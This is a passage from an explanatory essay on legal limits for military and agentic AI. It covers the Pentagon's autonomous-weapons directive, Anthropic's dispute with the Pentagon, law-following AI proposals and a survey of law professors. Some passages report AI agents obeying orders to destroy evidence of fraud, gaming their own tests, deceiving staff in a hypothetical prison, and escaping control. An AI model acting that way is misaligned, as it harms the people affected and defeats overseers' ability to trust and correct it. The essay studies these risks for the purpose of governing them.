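The Pentagon answered Anthropic's concerns by saying that the law already sets the limits. But US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

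Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that its operators can understand it. But the deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt. The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets, or cyber operations, such as an AI agent attacking a foreign power grid without human approval.

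A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 requires the secretary to tell Congress about changes within 30 days. Another law, passed a year later, requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's Pentagon contract depends partly on this policy. OpenAI reached the agreement on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and later published some of the wording. The agreement forbids using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It cites the January 2023 directive, and OpenAI maintains that this fixes the standard even if the Pentagon later relaxes it. But the clause prohibits only what existing rules prohibit, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply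 even where the rules allowed the weapon.

The law on surveillance has similar gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from commercial brokers. An analyst might take days to work out one person's movements and friendships from such data, but a model could do it for millions of people, and each purchase of the data might still be lawful.

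### Secret programmes and opaque models

A court can rule on whether a contract or a designation is legal, but finding out what the military does with a model afterwards is much harder. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, examines this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first box is government secrecy, which hides national security programmes from the public and often from Congress and the courts. The second is the AI model, whose decisions may be hard to explain even for people with full access.

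Secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. An inspector with a security clearance can ask the staff of a secret programme why they chose a target, but may get no useful explanation if the programme uses an opaque model. When a public service uses such a model, outside researchers can test it and affected people can complain, but researchers cannot test a model in a secret programme they do not know exists.

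The Pentagon's use of Claude closely fits this description. Anthropic trained the model but, unlike the Pentagon, cannot see how the military uses it. Neither can fully explain why Claude gives a particular answer. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Rao and Katsas suggested that this unpredictability was a reason to defer to the Pentagon's judgement. Deeks's argument supports the opposite conclusion, since officials who cannot explain a system need more outside scrutiny. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so opacity might justify strict tests for every supplier but does not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only one.

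### Who could draw the limits

Deeks looks for checks inside the executive, in Congress and among outsiders such as technology companies. The Anthropic dispute tests all three, as well as the courts.

The supplier usually knows the model's weaknesses best and can refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's refusal also made the dispute public, which few officials could have done without losing their jobs. But Anthropic is unelected, and Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position.

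A more practical objection is that the limits are weak. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, so it could not detect a breach of its two bans, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If one company's refusal sends the work to a less careful rival, the refusal may make an accident more likely. A refusal does the most good when the other leading suppliers insist on the same terms, but then the objection that private companies are setting military policy becomes much stronger.

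The executive has expertise and access that a supplier lacks, and Deeks wants its lawyers and inspectors to examine high-risk systems closely. But an internal check is of little use if the official doing it wants a particular outcome. The Pentagon already had a rule requiring the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before any designation under the 2010 law. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. It was four pages long, and he dated it three days after Hegseth had announced the result.

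Judges are independent of both sides, and Lin's ruling shows that they can expose weak reasoning. But they have to wait for someone to sue. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had attacked it publicly and the government put its whole record on the court's public docket. A person watched by a secret programme would probably never know. In 2013 lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged foreign surveillance, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Courts also decide only the question in front of them, and neither Lin nor the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Claude is safe enough to control a weapon.

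Of the four, only Congress could set a limit for every supplier and every future defence secretary. In a 2023 essay, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each secret operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. A similar law could require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI and report them to Congress. This would make someone clearly responsible and give legislators with security clearances a chance to object.

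In the Anthropic case, presidential approval would have made no difference, because Trump agreed with Hegseth. The reporting requirement would have needed to be stricter than the existing one. Under the 2010 law, Hegseth had to tell several committees which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no alternatives, and Congress did not ask for more. Deeks's proposal would work better if the Pentagon could not spend money on a system until its report was complete.

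Legislators could also write the limits into law, most easily in the defence bill that Congress passes each year. A human-control rule in the 2027 bill would bind the Pentagon only if both houses kept it in the final text. The rule would also need precise wording, because a ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit guns that protect ships from missiles, while a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement would add little to the directive. Legislators could require a person to approve any attack on people, allow autonomous defence against incoming missiles, and extend the rule to cyber operations that could cut off power or water. They could address part of Anthropic's other concern by barring the government from buying Americans' location data without a warrant.

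The main objection to relying on Congress is that it is slow and often settles for weaker measures. On AI and nuclear weapons, for example, it adopted only a statement of policy. Trump could also veto new limits. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, as it did on 1 January 2021, nine days after he vetoed that year's defence bill.

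## What legal scholars have added to the debate

Judges and legislators usually deal with AI one dispute or one bill at a time. Some legal scholars have asked broader questions, such as how much a society should spend to prevent a disaster that may never happen and whether lawyers can help build legal duties into machines.

### Law and catastrophe

Richard Posner was a US appeals court judge when he wrote *Catastrophe* (2004), an early book by a lawyer on extreme risks. He covered asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism, superintelligent machines and a physics experiment that some people feared might destroy the Earth. He mainly used cost-benefit analysis, multiplying the loss from a disaster by its probability. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. At that value, an experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year has an expected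 cost of $60 million a year.

Posner also worked backwards from spending to probability for dangers whose probability nobody knows. Suppose a government spends $300 million a year on preventing extinction by AI. Dividing that by the $600 trillion loss from extinction gives 1 in 2 million, the annual probability at which the spending breaks even if it removes the whole danger. If it removes only a tenth, the break-even probability is 1 in 200,000. Officials who think the true risk is higher have a reason to spend more.

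Posner's method requires officials to state their assumptions, but they must still estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe themselves. RAND's analysts called that probability deeply uncertain, so two officials could use the method and reach opposite conclusions.

Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. States would apply the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. They would also set up a body of experts, require laboratory safeguards and oversee scientific publications.

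A general treaty could cover a new technology without years of further negotiation. Its main weakness is that the three fields need different checks. Safety rules for a laboratory that handles viruses would do little to control a model that anyone can copy. A state might also reject the whole treaty because it objected to the rules for one technology.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published as an article in 2018, argue that researchers pay too much attention to single dramatic events. Civilisation could also collapse through slower, duller failures that make each other worse. They divide risk into three factors:

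Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the contact between them. For example, a false missile warning is a hazard, and a president having only ten minutes to decide is a vulnerability. Exposure depends on how directly the warning software feeds into the decision. A law that kept untested software out of that decision would reduce exposure even if the software still made mistakes.

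Liu and colleagues also classify vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from human nature or our place in the universe, some from inaction, and some from badly designed action, while others are deliberate. The proposal to deter AI projects by keeping data centres open to sabotage would create a deliberate vulnerability.

Legal scholars warn that reducing one risk can increase another. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents or reveal another country's hidden nuclear forces. A simple technical fix may also give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

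The drawback of this approach is its breadth. Liu and colleagues count public distrust of authorities as a possible vulnerability, and by that standard most social problems could qualify. Their categories help officials notice neglected weaknesses but give little guidance on which to fix first.

### The limits of analogy

Lawyers often deal with a new technology by comparing it to something familiar. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) warns that the comparison can settle a legal question before anyone has examined it.

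The legal test for a weapon is whether people can use it lawfully, while the test for a soldier is whether the soldier behaves lawfully. If an autonomous weapon counts as a weapon, it can meet the requirement of distinction between soldiers and civilians because a commander can send it somewhere with no civilians. If it counts as a combatant, it fails because it cannot reliably tell the two apart by itself.

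Crootof shows that both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons switch between comparing the machines to soldiers and comparing them to other weapons. Campaigners for a ban compare them to soldiers when arguing that machines cannot obey the law, and to weapons when arguing that a ban could work. Opponents of a ban say commanders can use the machines lawfully, like other weapons, but then praise them as soldiers who never get tired or angry. Crootof admits that she had done this herself.

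Two less common comparisons, to children and to animals, also fail. Both can act unpredictably in war without the intent needed for a war crime. But states ban child soldiers to protect children, a reason that hardly applies to machines. A shorter version of the argument, published in Just Security, suggests the closest match may be the dogs armies trained to carry explosives under tanks in the Second World War, but there is very little law about them.

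Crootof concludes that states need new rules for some problems. For instance, if a weapon keeps learning after deployment, the army may use something quite different from what its lawyers approved. States could limit each deployment, check and reset the weapon regularly, or forbid it to learn how to select targets. She adds that comparing an autonomous weapon to a single physical object can be misleading, since it might be malware or a network of sensors and robots.

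Schmitt draws the opposite lesson. He thinks much of the confusion disappears if lawyers keep to his distinction between unlawful weapons and the unlawful use of lawful ones. The distinction works well for a drone with fixed software but less well for a weapon that changes after its review, which is where Crootof's argument is strongest.

Courts have to use analogies while they wait for new treaties, and Crootof accepts that a good comparison can depend on the question. A self-driving truck can be treated as a vehicle when applying speed limits, but more like an employee when deciding who pays for a crash. In the Medicare case, comparing OpenAI's agent to a burglar would draw attention to intent, which a program cannot legally have, while comparing it to dangerous equipment would draw attention to OpenAI's precautions.

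### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal acts, especially when the agents work for governments. The agents would obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers no longer have to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers assumed they would.

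They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman". It would break the law whenever doing so helped its employer and the likely punishment was small enough. They compare it to American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him. Developers could instead design an agent to treat a legal duty as a reason to act, even when no one would catch it breaking the law.

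The main benefit of AI agents that follow the law would be protection against abuse of state power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse to help. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would remove that safeguard. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official powers.

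O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner the medicine he needs to save his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune.

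An experiment in *I must delete the evidence* (2026) suggests that developers cannot take such refusals for granted. In the scenario, a chief executive told AI agents to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten runs, DeepSeek v3.2 in nine and Grok-4 in five. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. These results come from one scenario, and newer models may behave differently.

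An agent could also obey the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses an AI system that is given all the world's laws and financial data and told to maximise profit legally. Such a system might find loopholes that no human would notice. The article calls it "a tall order" to make agents see themselves as bound by duty, partly because models already game the tests that measure their behaviour.

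*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent must obey the law whatever the employer wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects to applying those rules directly, because AI agents are fundamentally software, and instead uses agency law as a guide to the harms that designers should prevent. This is close to Crootof's advice, since it learns from agency law without treating a program as an employee.

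### When the law is unclear or silent

An AI agent told to obey the law still has to work out what the law is. If it relied on its own legal reasoning, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, assuming it does not bribe the judge or hide evidence. But many disputes about the executive's powers never reach a court, so the agent would often have no ruling to predict.

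Even if an agent's predictions were accurate, it would be hard to decide how sure it should be that an action is lawful before taking it. Suppose it faces 1,000 possible actions, each with an 80% chance of being lawful. If it acts whenever the chance is above 50%, it will take all 1,000 and break the law about 200 times. If it requires 95%, it will refuse all 1,000, including about 800 lawful ones. The Pentagon would see those refusals as the kind of failure it feared from Claude.

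It is also unclear who should make the final decision about whether an action is legal. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that harsh interrogation methods were legal, and the department later withdrew the advice. An agent that deferred to the lawyers would have helped with the interrogations, while one that refused would have overruled the officials responsible for advising the government. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open. They also worry that a single judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, so they suggest using randomly chosen panels of judges.

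The proposal would help most where the law is already clear. A law-following agent should refuse to break into Hugging Face or help make a biological weapon. The proposal would help much less where the law has no rule. No treaty forbids training superintelligence, and because existing law allows some of the surveillance and weapons work that Anthropic refused, an agent might accept it.

### Regulating effects and building in legal checks

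*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that governments have regulated AI by computing power because they never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Gupta and Reddie draw on humanitarian law and propose defining weaponisation by intent, capability and effects. Under their definition, AI becomes a weapon if someone deliberately uses it to do physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict. A system with the immediate capability to do these things, or to make them much easier, also counts as a weapon, whatever its developer intended.

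Gupta and Reddie point to small targeting models in Ukraine that run on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. A limit on large training runs would not cover these models. Gupta and Reddie want independent evaluators to test what systems can do, such as designing a new toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. Regulators would then adjust export controls to match the results. A limit on computing may still suit a treaty against superintelligence, which currently takes far more hardware to pursue than a targeting model does.

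The capability test could be too broad, because a general-purpose model with millions of peaceful users might count as a weapon if it could also help an attacker. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids a similar problem because its ban depends on an agent's purpose. Gupta and Reddie would exclude large models when no credible misuse exists, but misuse of a capable model is hard to rule out. They also admit that developers could train models to do well on the official tests.

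*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking legality while an AI agent is working. A register would name the person or organisation responsible for each agent. Software would compare the agent's proposed actions with digital contracts and legal rules, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. In the armed forces, the software could compare those actions with a digital version of an officer's mission plan.

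Such a check could prevent harm that courts would otherwise address months later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety.

Some rules suit automatic checks better than others. Software can stop a drone from leaving a ten-kilometre square, but a person still has to judge whether the military value of a target justifies the expected civilian deaths. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and unregistered participants among the limits of their design, and the most dangerous agent might be an unregistered one. They have not yet validated the design with evidence from use.

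### A survey of law professors

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 professors at leading law schools in the English-speaking world for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). They asked how much the law protects various groups, how much it should protect them, and whether it can predictably influence the distant future. They also asked whether future people could have standing, the right to bring a case in court.

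The professors wanted the law to give future generations more than three times the protection they thought it currently gives, or roughly as much as they thought it gives people alive today. About 72% considered law one of the most feasible and predictable ways to influence the long-term future. The professors thought environmental and constitutional law were especially promising, and they saw a plausible legal basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases. The results were similar across age, gender and political views.

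The survey's margin of error would be about four percentage points if the sample were random, but professors who cared about future generations may have been more likely to reply. The survey also left out most of the world's legal systems, including those of China and Russia. The emphasis on environmental law suggests that many respondents were thinking of climate change. Law professors also have a professional interest in believing that law is important. Their answers are good evidence that the subject has support among lawyers, but they are little help in judging whether any particular AI law would work.

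### Whether officials have used these ideas

An official text that cites a scholar and accepts the argument is good evidence of influence. In a 2021 paper on international law in cyberspace, for example, Germany said it essentially agreed with the *Tallinn Manual* that a state's cyber operations can breach another state's sovereignty.

Harvard Law School's human rights clinic co-wrote *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a UN expert, cited it in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Crootof (2015) notes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that a ban went from a campaign group's proposal to the subject of a meeting of more than 80 states in little over a year. The timing suggests that *Losing Humanity* helped put the subject on the agenda, but it did not persuade enough governments to adopt a ban.

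Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman had less success with their proposal that governments and experts write a manual on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The Heritage Foundation took up the proposal in *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and urged the United States to lead the work. But a think tank's support does not show that a government adopted the idea.

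The evidence for *Governing Boring Apocalypses* is weaker still. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report by the UN's disaster-risk office that explains how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures could combine into a global catastrophe. The report's framework closely resembles the paper's, but disaster specialists used these terms long before Liu and colleagues applied them to extinction. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, thank Maas and an official from that UN office for their help. This shows that the academics and the UN were in contact, but it doesn't show that the UN took the idea from them.

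Law-following AI has quickly attracted attention. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, featured O'Keefe and colleagues' article on its website. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). The proceedings do not present a consensus view, and two of the article's authors hold senior posts at the Institute for Law & AI.

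Several official texts resemble the proposal. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider when assessing serious risks. In the United States, a 2026 presidential memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. That rule restricts officials but does not require AI agents to refuse their orders. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies were already telling their agents to follow the law, so the article cannot be credited with that practice.

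*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, describes a July bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut it down. Blycha and colleagues proposed their similar "legal kill switch" in November, so it could not have influenced the bill.

### Whether scholars have neglected catastrophe

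Critics could fairly say that legal scholars have written a great deal about autonomous weapons and little about global catastrophe. Weapons lawyers have argued over the same questions since 2012. By contrast, the closest thing to a legal analysis of MAIM, Corn and Jensen's chapter, predates the proposal. Liu and colleagues' article has only 16 citations in Scopus, according to the University of Copenhagen's research portal, although other databases may count more.

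These examples are only part of the literature. Lawyers have studied nuclear and biological weapons for decades without always calling the subject catastrophic risk. Maas's work on arms control and Deeks's on the "double black box" also apply to catastrophic uses of AI. Liu and colleagues noted that most existential-risk research centres already listed law and policy among their interests.

The imbalance probably exists because lawyers who study autonomous weapons can work from treaty drafts, weapons reviews and reports of real attacks, while no court has ruled on an AI catastrophe. But some neglected questions are specific enough to study now, such as when a government must warn other countries that a military AI agent has escaped its control, and what evidence those countries would need to lawfully disable the computers running it.
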